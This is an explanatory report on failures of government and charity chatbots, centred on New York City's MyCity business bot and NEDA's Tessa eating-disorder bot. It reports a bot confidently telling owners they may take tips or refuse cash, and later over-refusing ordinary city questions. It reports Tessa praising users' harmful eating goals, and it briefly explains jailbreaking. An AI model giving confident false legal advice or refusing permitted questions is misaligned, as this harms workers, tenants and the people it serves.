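# What went wrong when governments and public services deployed conversational bots

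## How public-service chatbots work and where they can go wrong

A public-service chatbot is a program that answers typed questions from the public on behalf of a government body, a court or a charity. People ask, for example, when a tax return is due or whether they qualify for a benefit. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) calls these questions "citizen queries" and describes how people first took them to advice bureaus, in person or by telephone, then in the 2000s to search engines and government websites, and now to language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Since about 2020, many public bodies have deployed their own chatbots to answer such questions. Some of these bots have misstated tax rules, told people to break the law, or given dieting tips to people with eating disorders.

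A public-service bot usually has an operator and a vendor. The operator is the public body or charity that offers the bot to the public. The vendor is the company that supplies or runs the bot, or the model inside it. A city can operate a bot even if a vendor owns every part of it, and a wrong answer then appears under the city's name although nobody at the city wrote it.

### Rule-based and generative chatbots

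A rule-based chatbot matches a question to one of a fixed set of answers that people wrote in advance. Staff might draft 300 answers and list the phrasings that should lead to each one. When a user types a question, the software picks the closest entry, using keywords or a statistical classifier, and displays the text. A lawyer can read all 300 answers before launch, and no user will ever get an answer that is not among them. These chatbots typically fail in mundane ways: the software picks the wrong entry, staff forget to update an entry after the law changes, or nothing fits and the software asks the user to rephrase. Such failures can still cost someone money. A fixed answer also doesn't account for circumstances its writer did not foresee.

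In a generative chatbot, a language model writes a new answer to each question. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next, and it builds its answer from a series of these predictions. The choice of words is normally somewhat random, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. A generative bot can cope with misspellings, half-formed questions and unusual personal situations, which is a large part of its appeal to public bodies. But because it writes each answer only when someone asks, nobody can check the answers before launch. The operator can only test a sample of questions and hope that they resemble what people will ask.

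### One question, from start to finish

Suppose a city has a law that shops must take cash from customers at the counter, with an exception for telephone and online orders. A shopkeeper opens the city's generative chatbot and asks whether the shop can refuse cash. The right answer is no. (The example is not far-fetched: New York City's business chatbot got this question wrong.)

Before the language model answers, the bot's software finds relevant official pages and gives them to the model, a step called retrieval. In a common design, the software has already cut the city's website into short passages and converted each one into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the shopkeeper's question the same way and picks the handful of passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

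Several things can go wrong before the model writes anything. The city may never have written a page about the cash law, or may have left it out of the bot's collection. The collection may also hold an outdated copy of the page, saved before the law passed. Majithia and colleagues, who built their test questions from the British government's website, gov.uk, warn that their answers will go out of date as policies change. A bot's stored pages go out of date in the same way. Even when the right, current page is available, the software may pick another one, perhaps about paying for city permits by card, because its wording is closer to the question.

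The software then combines the passages with the question and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model and is not normally visible to users. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of question answering about AI policy, used a typical instruction to answer only from the supplied text, followed by "If the context is insufficient, say so clearly without guessing." Most operators would sensibly want something similar, but a system prompt is only more text for the model to process. Training makes the model likely, but not certain, to follow it.

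The model then writes an answer, and it can misread the page even when it has the right one. It might apply the exception for online orders to the whole shop, leading a shopkeeper who sells a few things online to believe, wrongly, that the counter can go card-only too.

Given the wrong page or no page, the model can invent an answer. Shops in many places may lawfully refuse cash, and models' training text reflects that. A model without the city's page can therefore say confidently that a shop may refuse cash, even though that is true only elsewhere. A confident statement that neither the model's sources nor the facts support is called a hallucination. One explanation for hallucinations is how developers score their models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, point out that most tests give credit for a correct answer and take nothing off for a wrong one. Since a guess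 can only raise the score, developers who train towards such scores end up with models that guess.

A guardrail is any filter, rule or instruction meant to stop certain questions or answers. It may screen the question before the model receives it, form part of the system prompt, or check the draft answer before it goes out. The typical fault of guardrails is needless refusal. If the operator has forbidden "legal advice", a shopkeeper who asks whether a shop may refuse cash seems to be requesting it, so the bot apologises and declines to answer, even though the right page is in its collection. Majithia and colleagues had a related problem when they used a model to write the reference answers for their test. They had to adjust its instructions so that it would not send people to other authorities unnecessarily.

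Guardrails can also miss factual errors, which matters for nearly everything in the later cases. A filter for insults or talk of weapons won't flag a polite, grammatical sentence that gets the cash law backwards. To catch that error, the filter would need accurate information about the law.

Finally, the answer appears on the shopkeeper's screen, often with a link to a source page and a disclaimer that the bot can make mistakes. The link helps only those who open it. Courts and agencies have considered the legal effect of such disclaimers, but a disclaimer does not make the answer more accurate, and it leaves the checking to a person who came to the bot because they did not know the rule.

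### How small error rates multiply

Each step can look respectable by itself while the whole chain does noticeably worse. Take some illustrative numbers, which describe no real bot. Retrieval finds the right page 90% of the time. Given the right page, the model reads it correctly 95% of the time. Then the share of answers that rest on a correctly read page is

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5%.

Out of 1,000 shopkeepers, 900 get an answer written with the right page available to the model. The model reads that page correctly for 855 of them and misreads it for the other 45. If 2% of the correctly read pages are out of date, about 838 shopkeepers get an answer based on a current page that the model read correctly.

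People also tend to ask more than one question. Someone opening a café might ask the bot five, and if errors are independent, the chance that all five answers rest on a correctly read page is 0.855 to the fifth power, or about 46%. Real errors are probably not independent, since a bot that lacks one page on food licences may well lack related pages, so this is a rough guide to how quickly reliability falls with each added question.

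Perfecting retrieval alone would raise the figure only from 85.5% to 95%, because the misreadings would remain. The title of *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* is a stronger warning to operators who plan to fix a bot by improving its search.

Retrieval fails for the other 100 shopkeepers, but not all of them get wrong answers. The bot may reply that it has no relevant information, so they lose a minute and telephone instead. It may also answer anyway, and sometimes the answer is right by luck or because of the model's training. The 85.5% is therefore not the bot's accuracy, and the harm done by the other 14.5% depends heavily on how often the bot answers when retrieval has failed.

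### How often current models guess

Models differ enormously in this. The most regular figures come from a quiz called AA-Omniscience, run by a company that tests AI models for a living. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, law and health among them, and a grading model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The company then works out what it calls a "hallucination rate". It is really a guessing rate, and the formula in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is

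guessing rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Of the other 40, it answers 20 wrongly, gets 4 partly right and declines 16. Its guessing rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%, although it answered only 20% of all the questions wrongly.

The figures below come from two 2026 Artificial Analysis publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November). The effort setting controls how much computation a model uses before it answers.

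| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | October 2026 |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | October 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 50% | October 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra (maximum) | 50% | October 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum) | 55% | November 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 59% | November 2026 |

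An operator cannot avoid the problem by buying the most capable model. GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models for general ability, has the highest guessing rate in the table. Jackson and colleagues had found the same disconnect between general ability and guessing a year earlier, among 2025 models.

The model that answers the most questions correctly is not necessarily the best choice. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The net score and guessing rate it reported for Claude Opus 5.5 imply that the model answered roughly 65% of the questions correctly and 17% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly and, by the same arithmetic, only 5% incorrectly. The extra correct answers may be worth the extra errors to somebody writing a first draft of an essay, but it is hard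 to see how they could be for a tax agency, since a person who gets no answer can still phone and ask.

Jackson and colleagues designed the quiz to measure what a model can recall unaided, so these percentages are not error rates for government chatbots. The model gets no documents or search tools, only an instruction to answer if it is confident and otherwise to abstain. They also made the questions hard enough that only an expert in the field would know the answers. A shopkeeper's question about cash is much easier, and a working bot can consult the city's page. The quiz does give some indication of what might happen when retrieval finds nothing useful and the model must either decline to answer or rely on memory.

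*Know Or Not* (2025) reproduces the missing-page fault much more closely than a general knowledge quiz does. Its tests draw on public-policy material from Singapore, including health insurance, and deliberately leave the information needed for an answer out of the text given to the model. A good bot should then decline to answer. An operator could run the same test on its own website before launch by removing the page on cash and asking the bot about cash.

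Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models on government questions, using 22,066 questions and answers generated from gov.uk with phrasing borrowed from real people on online forums. The models seldom declined to answer, gave long responses, and varied enough in performance to undermine their usefulness. These were general-purpose models rather than any government's bot, so the results don't apply directly to deployed services. They do suggest that operators will have to work to make a bot decline questions it can't answer.

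### What is different about an official bot

Consumer chatbots make all the same mistakes, but a wrong answer from an official bot matters more, first of all because people have good reason to trust, say, a tax agency about tax. Someone who would double-check an answer from a general-purpose chatbot may see no need to check one from the government.

People who use public services also can't switch to another provider. An annoyed customer can change banks, but there is one tax agency and one probate court, and if either replaces its telephone line with a bot, people are left with the bot. Their questions concern rules with legal consequences. The shopkeeper who follows the wrong answer about cash risks a fine, and others could miss a filing deadline or lose a benefit.

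Much of this damage goes unnoticed. Majithia and colleagues describe the effects of misinformation on the person asking as "severe, negative, likely invisible". Someone told by a bot that they do not qualify for a payment will probably not apply, and the agency's records will not show the missing application. An operator that counts complaints may therefore conclude that its bot is doing well. Human staff, the fair standard of comparison, also give wrong answers, but a clerk's misunderstanding affects only the people that clerk serves, while a fault in a bot's collection of pages can affect everyone who asks.

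### Who is asking

When a bot gives a bad answer, it matters who asked the question. An ordinary user, like the shopkeeper, asks in good faith the kind of question the service invites. A tester is a journalist, auditor or researcher who asks questions to check the answers. An adversarial user tries to make the bot misbehave for fun, research or gain.

A jailbreak is a user's deliberate and successful attempt to make a bot ignore its operator's rules. Jailbreaks are possible because the model receives both the operator's system prompt and the user's message as text, and its tendency to prioritize the operator's text is learned in training. A user can work against that tendency, for instance by asking the model to play a character with no rules.

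"Jailbreaking" has a narrow meaning, and operators in trouble have an interest in stretching it. If a shopkeeper asks about cash and the bot gets the law backwards, nobody has jailbroken it. Nor has a journalist who tests the bot by typing in the shopkeeper's question word for word, and the answer is good evidence of what shopkeepers have been told. An answer that took an hour of coaxing is evidence of how well the bot resists attack, but it is little evidence of what happens to people who simply ask.

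## New York City's business chatbot

On 16 October 2023, New York City Mayor Eric Adams announced a generative chatbot for people who run a business or want to start one, along with a citywide plan for using AI responsibly. The bot was part of MyCity, a web portal that Adams had promised as a "one-stop shop" for city services. It may have gone online a few weeks earlier. The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected auditor, dates the launch to September in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025).

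The NYC Mayor's Office promised business owners "actionable and trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023). The topics it listed included compliance with regulations and "best practices to avoid violations and fines", so an owner who asked the bot about the law was using it as the city intended. The same announcement called the bot a pilot in a "beta phase", the software industry's term for an unfinished product released to users for testing.

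The city's Office of Technology and Innovation and its Department of Small Business Services were responsible for the bot. Microsoft supplied the AI through its Azure cloud computing service, and the software company Nuvalence worked on the tool with the small business department.

### The wrong answers and the actual rules

Five months after the launch, journalists tested the bot with questions a business owner might ask. The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology, published the results on 29 March 2024 in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (republished 2026). Two New York newsrooms, Documented and The City, co-published the story.

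The bot's page at that time gave visitors little reason to doubt the answers. A notice described the bot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", while a smaller note warned that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The page also suggested checking answers against the links provided with them, but the bot often gave none.

The reporters were testing the bot, but they asked straightforward questions, such as "do I have to accept tenants on rental assistance?" The table compares the bot's main errors with the law as of spring 2024. The first four errors come from The Markup's tests. The minimum-wage error comes from *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* by Allen, a Reuters reporter who tried the bot the following week.

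| Question | Bot's answer | Actual rule | Legal source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No, although some employers may count tips towards the minimum wage | New York Labor Law, section 196-d; federal Fair Labor Standards Act |
| Must a landlord accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives | New York City Human Rights Law |
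| May a shop or restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, for purchases made in person | New York City Local Law 34 of 2020 |
| Must an employer tell staff about schedule changes? | No regulations exist | Yes, in fast food and retail | New York City Fair Workweek Law |
| What is the city's minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour since January 2024 | New York Labor Law, section 652 |

Quartz noted that the city had the voucher rule on its own website, which said that discriminating against tenants over a lawful source of income had been illegal since 2008.

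All five wrong answers favour the person most likely to ask the question. A restaurant owner who followed them would underpay waiters by a dollar an hour, keep their tips and change their shifts without notice. The owner would risk penalties, but the staff, who might never have heard of the bot, would lose money first. Similarly, if a landlord followed the voucher answer, a tenant would lose the flat.

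Rosalind Black, the citywide housing director at the legal aid organisation Legal Services NYC, ran her own tests after hearing from The Markup and found more errors. The bot told her that a landlord could lawfully lock out a tenant and that there were no limits on residential rents. In fact, a landlord may not lock out anyone who has lived in a home for 30 days, and many of the city's flats are rent-stabilised. Black wanted the city to take the bot down if it could not be made accurate. The bot also wrongly suggested to The Markup that funeral homes could conceal their prices, which the Federal Trade Commission forbids. It made similar errors when asked questions in other languages.

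### The same question, asked again

A single bad reply from a generative bot might be a fluke, so The Markup had ten staff members each ask the same question about housing vouchers. All ten got the wrong answer, though one reporter did get the right one at some point.

If the bot had answered the voucher question wrongly only half the time, ten wrong answers in a row would occur about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5 to the tenth power is 1 in 1,024). Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, and most landlords who asked that question in that period probably got the wrong answer. The result doesn't establish the bot's overall error rate, because the staff may well have asked at around the same time, and this was one of thousands of questions people might ask.

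The bot answered other questions less consistently. *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior*, The Markup's follow-up the next week, reports that a tenant lawyer asked the bot whether New Yorkers may withhold rent if a landlord does not make repairs, and got a flat no. Reporters asked the identically worded question twice and got two very different replies, in one of which the bot said it was "not a lawyer". They suspected that the city was changing the bot while they tested it.

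The bot was still giving inconsistent answers in 2025. When the New York City Comptroller's auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its rubbish five feet from its property line, the bot first replied that it had no information, then answered the identical question in detail. Small changes in wording also affected its answers. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" got no useful reply, while "5 year old kid" got a full one, and even typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. The auditors pointed out that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or with English as a second language.

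### What may have gone wrong inside the bot

The city never published an explanation for the bot's errors. Allen asked City Hall and Microsoft about the cause and got no answer from either. A fuller version of the same Reuters report, in 21st Century Chronicle, adds that Microsoft declined to say what the cause might be, and that the technology office expected to "significantly mitigate inaccurate answers" as early as the following week. Without the bot's logs, outsiders can only infer the cause from its answers, some of which are more informative than others.

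The reply about tips is the most revealing because it included the bot's reasoning. Wilkins quotes it at length in *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot*. The bot correctly reported a rule from the city's payroll and tip-reporting information that workers who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer. It then concluded that "you are allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips", although the reporting rule doesn't determine who owns the money. Two faults probably combined to produce this answer. Retrieval seems to have found a page that shared the question's vocabulary but did not answer it, and the model drew a conclusion from the page when it could have replied that the page did not settle the matter.

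The bot said "There are no regulations in New York City that require businesses to accept cash", and it made much the same claim about schedule changes. A bot can give such an answer when the relevant page is missing from its collection, or retrieval misses it, and the model then responds as if no rule exists. This would help explain why so many errors favoured business owners, who may do as they please where there is no rule. But the model could equally have relied on its training text, and the published answers don't show which happened.

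The bot most likely got the minimum wage wrong because its information was out of date. The $15 figure was correct when the bot launched but became outdated on 1 January 2024, eleven weeks after Adams announced it. A page saved in autumn 2023 would have contained that figure, and so would a model's older training text.

The bot's sources may not have covered housing. According to the notice on its page, its information came from the Department of Small Business Services, which does not enforce the law on housing vouchers. If housing was not covered, the bot needed a guardrail that made it decline housing questions, and it had no working guardrail of this kind in March 2024.

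In another answer, the bot appears to have misread a city document. A reporter for StateScoop's *After giving wrong answers, NYC chatbot to stay online for testing* asked whether businesses may refuse to serve violent customers. The bot said they may not, because the city's Business Owner Bill of Rights ensures that owners treat all customers courteously. The document actually sets out the courteous treatment that business owners can expect from city inspectors.

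The city came closest to an official explanation six months later, at a City Council hearing in September 2024. Matthew Fraser, its chief technology officer, described a move from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to its GPT-4 and added controls on the bot's responses. The summary in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024) presents these as measures against inaccuracy. A better model might well have avoided the mistake about tips, but it would not supply a missing page about cash. The summary does not say which errors the new model fixed.

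### The mayor's defence

Kevin Kim, the commissioner of small business services, praised the bot at a panel discussion weeks before its errors became public. The Markup describes a recording in which Kim called trust "the most important thing" when a government uses AI and said the bot had earned it. He also said "That can't happen to government," alluding to Air Canada, whose chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds.

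When reporters questioned Adams on 2 April 2024, he accepted that the bot was "wrong in some areas" but refused to take it offline (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2024). He argued that only real use would expose the remaining faults: "You can't live in the lab. You can't stay in the lab forever." His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the bot to MapQuest, an online map service that sent drivers the wrong way in its early days but improved with time.

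The Markup asked about tips, cash and shift changes, which are routine matters for a restaurant. A city lawyer could have tested the same questions in an afternoon before the launch. People do phrase some questions in ways that no test team will think of, and the later trouble over a "kid 5 year old" is an example.

Learning from use also requires somebody to notice the mistakes. Maria Torres-Springer, a deputy mayor, asked New Yorkers to send feedback "so it can learn and we can learn". Owners who don't know the cash law are unlikely to notice and report a wrong answer about it. But Andrew Rigie, who heads a trade association for the city's restaurants and bars and had welcomed the portal at its launch, told The Markup that a business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies. The errors in the table were still there after five months of real use.

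Deputy Mayor Levy objected that the bot served small businesses and that many of the reporters' questions had nothing to do with them. That is a reasonable complaint about some of the housing questions, though many small businesses also rent out flats. It does not apply to the questions about tips, cash, wages or schedules. When a reporter asked whether notice of schedule changes was a small-business question, Adams agreed that it was.

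Lewis-Martin complained that the journalists should have brought their findings to the city first. The Markup had contacted the technology office before publication, and its article included the reply from the office's spokesperson, Leslie Brown, who said the bot "has already provided thousands of people with timely, accurate answers" and would keep improving.

*New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024), an Associated Press report, quoted several specialists who disagreed with the mayor. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a centre for responsible AI at New York University, called his approach "reckless and irresponsible". Jevin West of the University of Washington argued that people give government "a different level of trust", so officials have to consider what happens to someone who follows the advice. For comparison, Los Angeles's chief information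 officer, Ted Ross, said that the city closely curated the content its chatbots could use and that they did not use large language models.

Rigie told Allen that "it defeats the purpose" if owners have to ask a lawyer whether the bot's answer is right.

### New warnings and a slow repair

The city changed the warnings before it fixed the answers. Within days of the first story, the page described the bot as "a beta product" whose responses might be "inaccurate or incomplete", and told visitors to double-check everything and not to "use its responses as legal or professional advice". Torres-Springer cited such a warning when defending the bot on 2 April. According to The Markup, the city had only just added it, while Offenhartz describes an existing caveat that the city had strengthened.

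The new wording was hard to reconcile with the launch announcement. A tool for avoiding violations and fines is useful only if it gives legal information, and the city was now asking owners not to rely on it for that. The bot's answers also contradicted the warning. The Markup reports that when a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice." Presumably the city had put the disclaimer on the web page but not in the system prompt.

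The errors took longer to fix. On Wednesday 3 April StateScoop still got the wrong answer about tips. The same day Offenhartz reported new wrong answers, including that an employer may fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or for refusing to cut off dreadlocks. The bot also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten if it told its customers. That answer was widely repeated, but the one about harassment complaints is more worrying, since few restaurateurs will have needed to ask about rat-bitten cheese. On Thursday Allen found that the bot still gave the wrong answer about cash. By Friday it answered some of the original questions correctly, according to Entrepreneur, but it still gave the minimum wage as $15.

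Over the following months, the city improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the bot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Brick Underground, a New York property website, noted that the page now said the bot had little information beyond the city's business topics. In March 2025, the city widened the bot's scope again by adding material from 311, its general information service.

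The New York City Comptroller examined the result that summer and found that the bot now often refused questions it should have answered. When asked about rubbish collection, business licences or cash assistance, it could reply, "My knowledge is currently limited to New York City government topics", even though all three are such topics. The technology office itself had reviewed 48 questions that the bot should have handled and found that 23 had gone unanswered, including one about who the mayor was. Such refusals do less damage than false legal advice, but they leave people to do the searching that the bot was meant to save them.

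The office claimed that the bot was more than 95% accurate every week, produced almost no hallucinations and received negative feedback on about 2.25% of responses. The Comptroller objected that the office had left some questions out of the accuracy calculation. With those included, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. If those rates held for both July and August, when people asked about 2,200 questions, roughly 160 to 330 questions did not get an answer that the office itself would grade as accurate.

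The dissatisfaction rate depends heavily on how it is calculated. Only 70 of those 2,200 questions drew a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 50 of the 70 were negative. That is 71% of the ratings, which is the auditors' figure, but only 2.3% of all questions, which is close to the office's number. The office's method counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' percentage may overstate dissatisfaction, because annoyed people may be more likely to click. Neither figure measures how many users were satisfied with a wrong answer.

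The Comptroller also recommended structured testing to look for flaws. The office replied that it already did such testing and produced a one-page summary of a test from 2023, but the summary had too little detail for the auditors to tell whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. Adams had defended the bot's errors as those of a pilot, but officials said they had no plans to take it out of beta. By then it had been in beta for about two years, and the city had added a whole new body of content to it during that time.

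### Cost and closure

Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams as mayor in January 2026. Later that month, he blamed Adams for a $12 billion budget gap and cited the chatbot as an example of waste (City & State, *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*, 2026). He called it "functionally unusable" and said it "was costing the administration around half a million dollars". His spokesperson, Dora Pekec, told The Markup that a member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested that cutting the bot could save money.

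By 4 February 2026, the city had replaced the bot with a notice saying that the "beta test has ended" and directing visitors to the city's main website. The notice, as Wilkins quotes it, did not correct any of the bot's earlier answers. In July, City & State reported that the city was overdue in creating an office, required by a 2025 law, to review its algorithmic tools.

Mamdani acknowledged that saving half a million dollars could not close a $12 billion gap. It is unclear what the half a million covers. The Markup puts the reported cost of building the bot's foundations at nearly $600,000, a similar amount, which suggests that Mamdani meant the cost of construction. If so, the city had already spent the money and could not save it. He could also have meant an annual running cost.

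No public figure exists for the cost of maintaining the chatbot. In September 2024 Fraser told the Council that his own staff maintained it and the city paid for the vendor's licences, but the published exchange, in citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024), gives no sums for either. Part of the difficulty is that the city's master agreement with Microsoft is not in the public record, according to *NYC Council Testimony AI Now MyCity Portal September 2024* (2024) from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry.

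Spending on MyCity as a whole is not much clearer. By the time of that hearing, the city had registered 97 contracts with 32 vendors for the portal and committed more than $60 million. The technology office could not give a detailed breakdown, according to the New York City Council's *Chair Jennifer Gutiérrez Leads Key Oversight Hearing on MyCity Portal* (2024). New York Focus' *How Eric Adams's MyCity Portal Became a $100 Million Question Mark* (2025) reports that the largest share of the money went through "delivery orders", purchases that have no spending cap and often bypass registration with the Comptroller. Total spending later passed $100 million. On the reported figures, the chatbot accounts for well under 1% of that, though nobody outside the city government can check this.

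### Whether anyone followed the advice

No one has publicly identified a business owner, landlord or anyone else who acted on one of the bot's wrong answers. The Markup wrote in its first story that it was "hard to know" whether anyone had, and none of its reports up to the closure names anyone who did. Rigie had heard from owners who were puzzled by the answers, which suggests that those owners, at least, did not simply follow the bot's advice.

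This is weak evidence that no harm occurred. Rebecca Williams of the American Civil Liberties Union described to StateScoop a tenant who asks what to do about a landlord's neglect, gets the wrong answer and never exercises their rights. "But how do you measure that?" she asked. Such a tenant would not know to complain, and a waiter whose employer keeps the tips may not learn that a city website had described this as allowed.

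According to The Markup, the city told users that it would review their questions to improve the answers and otherwise delete the data within 30 days. Fraser told the Council that the bot collected nothing that could identify a user. This protected users' privacy, but it also meant that the city could not contact the people who had asked about tips, vouchers and cash when it learned in March 2024 that the bot's answers had been wrong.

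## Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. Unlike New York's business bot, it had published evidence supporting it when it went online. Academic psychologists wrote its replies, read tens of thousands of its users' messages and ran a randomised trial, which found modest benefits. In May 2023 NEDA withdrew the bot because it had given dieting advice to people who told it they had an eating disorder. By then the vendor, Cass, had added a generative feature that the trial version lacked.

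### A scripted course for women at risk

Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online course for preventing eating disorders. The course draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change the habits that go with them. Participants did better when a human moderator encouraged them, but moderators cost too much for a programme meant to reach many people. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe how they tried to get some of the same benefit from a chatbot. NEDA began funding the work in 2018, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*.

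The chatbot version of the course, called Body Positive, had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as the thin ideal, media images, critical comments, exercise and bingeing. The researchers encouraged users to complete two conversations a week, so the course took about a month.

The researchers built Tessa as a rule-based chatbot on a platform from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass. The platform used some AI to judge whether a message was positive, negative or unsure, and the software then picked a matching reply. The AI could pick an unsuitable reply but could not write a new one. Because Tessa used this AI, *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that the chatbot was never truly rule-based, and Chan and colleagues themselves call it a hybrid.

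The course was for women aged 18 to 30 who did not have an eating disorder but whose worries about weight and shape put them at risk of one. During screening, the researchers turned away women who appeared to have an eating disorder and suggested places to find help, including NEDA's helpline.

### Small benefits in a trial of 700 women

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and her colleagues published the trial as *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022). They randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed both groups for six months.

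| Outcome | Chatbot group compared with waiting list, 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns about weight and shape | Larger fall (d = −0.20, p = .03) | Larger fall (d = −0.19, p = .04) |
| Acceptance of the thin ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | Larger fall (d = −0.29, p = .003) | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
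| Odds of not having a clinical eating disorder | 2.37 times as high (95% interval 1.37 to 4.11) | 2.13 times as high (95% interval 1.26 to 3.59) |

The letter d stands for the gap between the two groups, measured in standard deviations, which show how much people's scores vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means the average woman in the chatbot group improved more than about 58% of the women on the waiting list. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

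The last row is the most encouraging, but odds ratios are easy to misread. Suppose 80 of every 100 women on the waiting list (an invented figure) had no eating disorder after three months, which is odds of 4 to 1. Odds 2.37 times as high would be about 9.5 to 1, or roughly 90 women in 100. The interval is wide, running from about 85 women to 94 on the same assumption.

C. Barr Taylor, one of the researchers, told The Hospitalist that he was "surprised by the effectiveness" of the bot. Even a small effect is worth having from a cheap automated course if it reaches enough people. The women on the waiting list got no programme during the trial, so it didn't test whether Tessa was better than a leaflet or a person.

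### What the transcripts contained

Chan and colleagues also read people's messages to the bot and its replies. The bot received 52,129 messages from 2,409 people between September 2019 and May 2020. Seven members of the team divided up the transcripts and reviewed them monthly for six months.

The most common problem was that people wrote things the script was not designed to handle. Sometimes this was merely annoying. One user said she would stop joining in negative talk about bodies because she was "only hurting myself". The phrase triggered the platform's crisis module, which asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, but the conversation kept repeating itself until she gave up.

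Other replies could have done harm because the script tended to praise users for taking part, whatever they had written. When one person recalled feeling best about their body while underweight, the bot called it "awesome" that they could remember feeling confident. It also congratulated a user whose goal for healthy eating was not to eat.

The researchers replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. If a user gave that goal, the bot would now thank them for thinking about the question, but it would still not challenge the goal. The team reviewed 26,305 lines of user comments from 10 March 2020 onwards, after many such changes, and only a few involved errors, all of them minor.

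Scripts don't guarantee safety, but when a reviewer finds a bad line, the author can correct it for all later users. A generative bot has no fixed line to rewrite, and a fix that works for one phrasing of a question may fail for another.

The team also learned that software changes could break things that had worked. After they added a system-wide reminder message, some users could not stop the bot from contacting them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommended that operators keep reading transcripts even after a bot is finished, in case a later change introduces faults. Reading the transcripts took the team at most 60 hours over six months.

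### The union and the helpline

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that the charity offered it to visitors at risk of an eating disorder but not to people it judged to have one. Cass ran the bot free of charge.

People who wanted to talk to a human could use NEDA's helpline, which had operated for more than 20 years. According to WHYY, a handful of paid staff and between 90 and 165 volunteers at a time answered calls and messages, and nearly 70,000 people used the service in 2022. The pandemic had more than doubled the number of contacts. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of people who got in touch for the first time, and replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days. More of the people getting in touch were suicidal or suffering abuse, and the helpline's managers said it was never meant to handle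 such cases.

The staff were struggling too. Abbie Harper, a helpline worker, writes in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023) that she and her colleagues asked management in summer 2022 for more staff, better training and chances of promotion, but not for more money. When they felt nothing had changed, they sought to form a union. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs union elections, counted four votes in favour and none against on 17 March 2023 and certified the result on 27 March, according to its *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023).

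Four days later, on 31 March, NEDA told the staff it was closing the helpline and they would lose their jobs. Geoff Craddock, the board chair, said on a call that NEDA would wind the service down, "with a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology, expected around June 1." An email to volunteers the same day announced a "pivot" to AI-assisted technology. Harper reports that NEDA offered the volunteers other roles, including as "testers" of Tessa.

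Harper called the closure "union busting, plain and simple". NEDA denied that the closure was connected to the union. It argued that its volunteers had no crisis training and that legal duties to report abuse and self-harm were raising its risks and its insurance premiums. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told VentureBeat that the charity had been considering the closure for three years. The union has good reason to be suspicious of the timing, but the long waits had begun before the vote.

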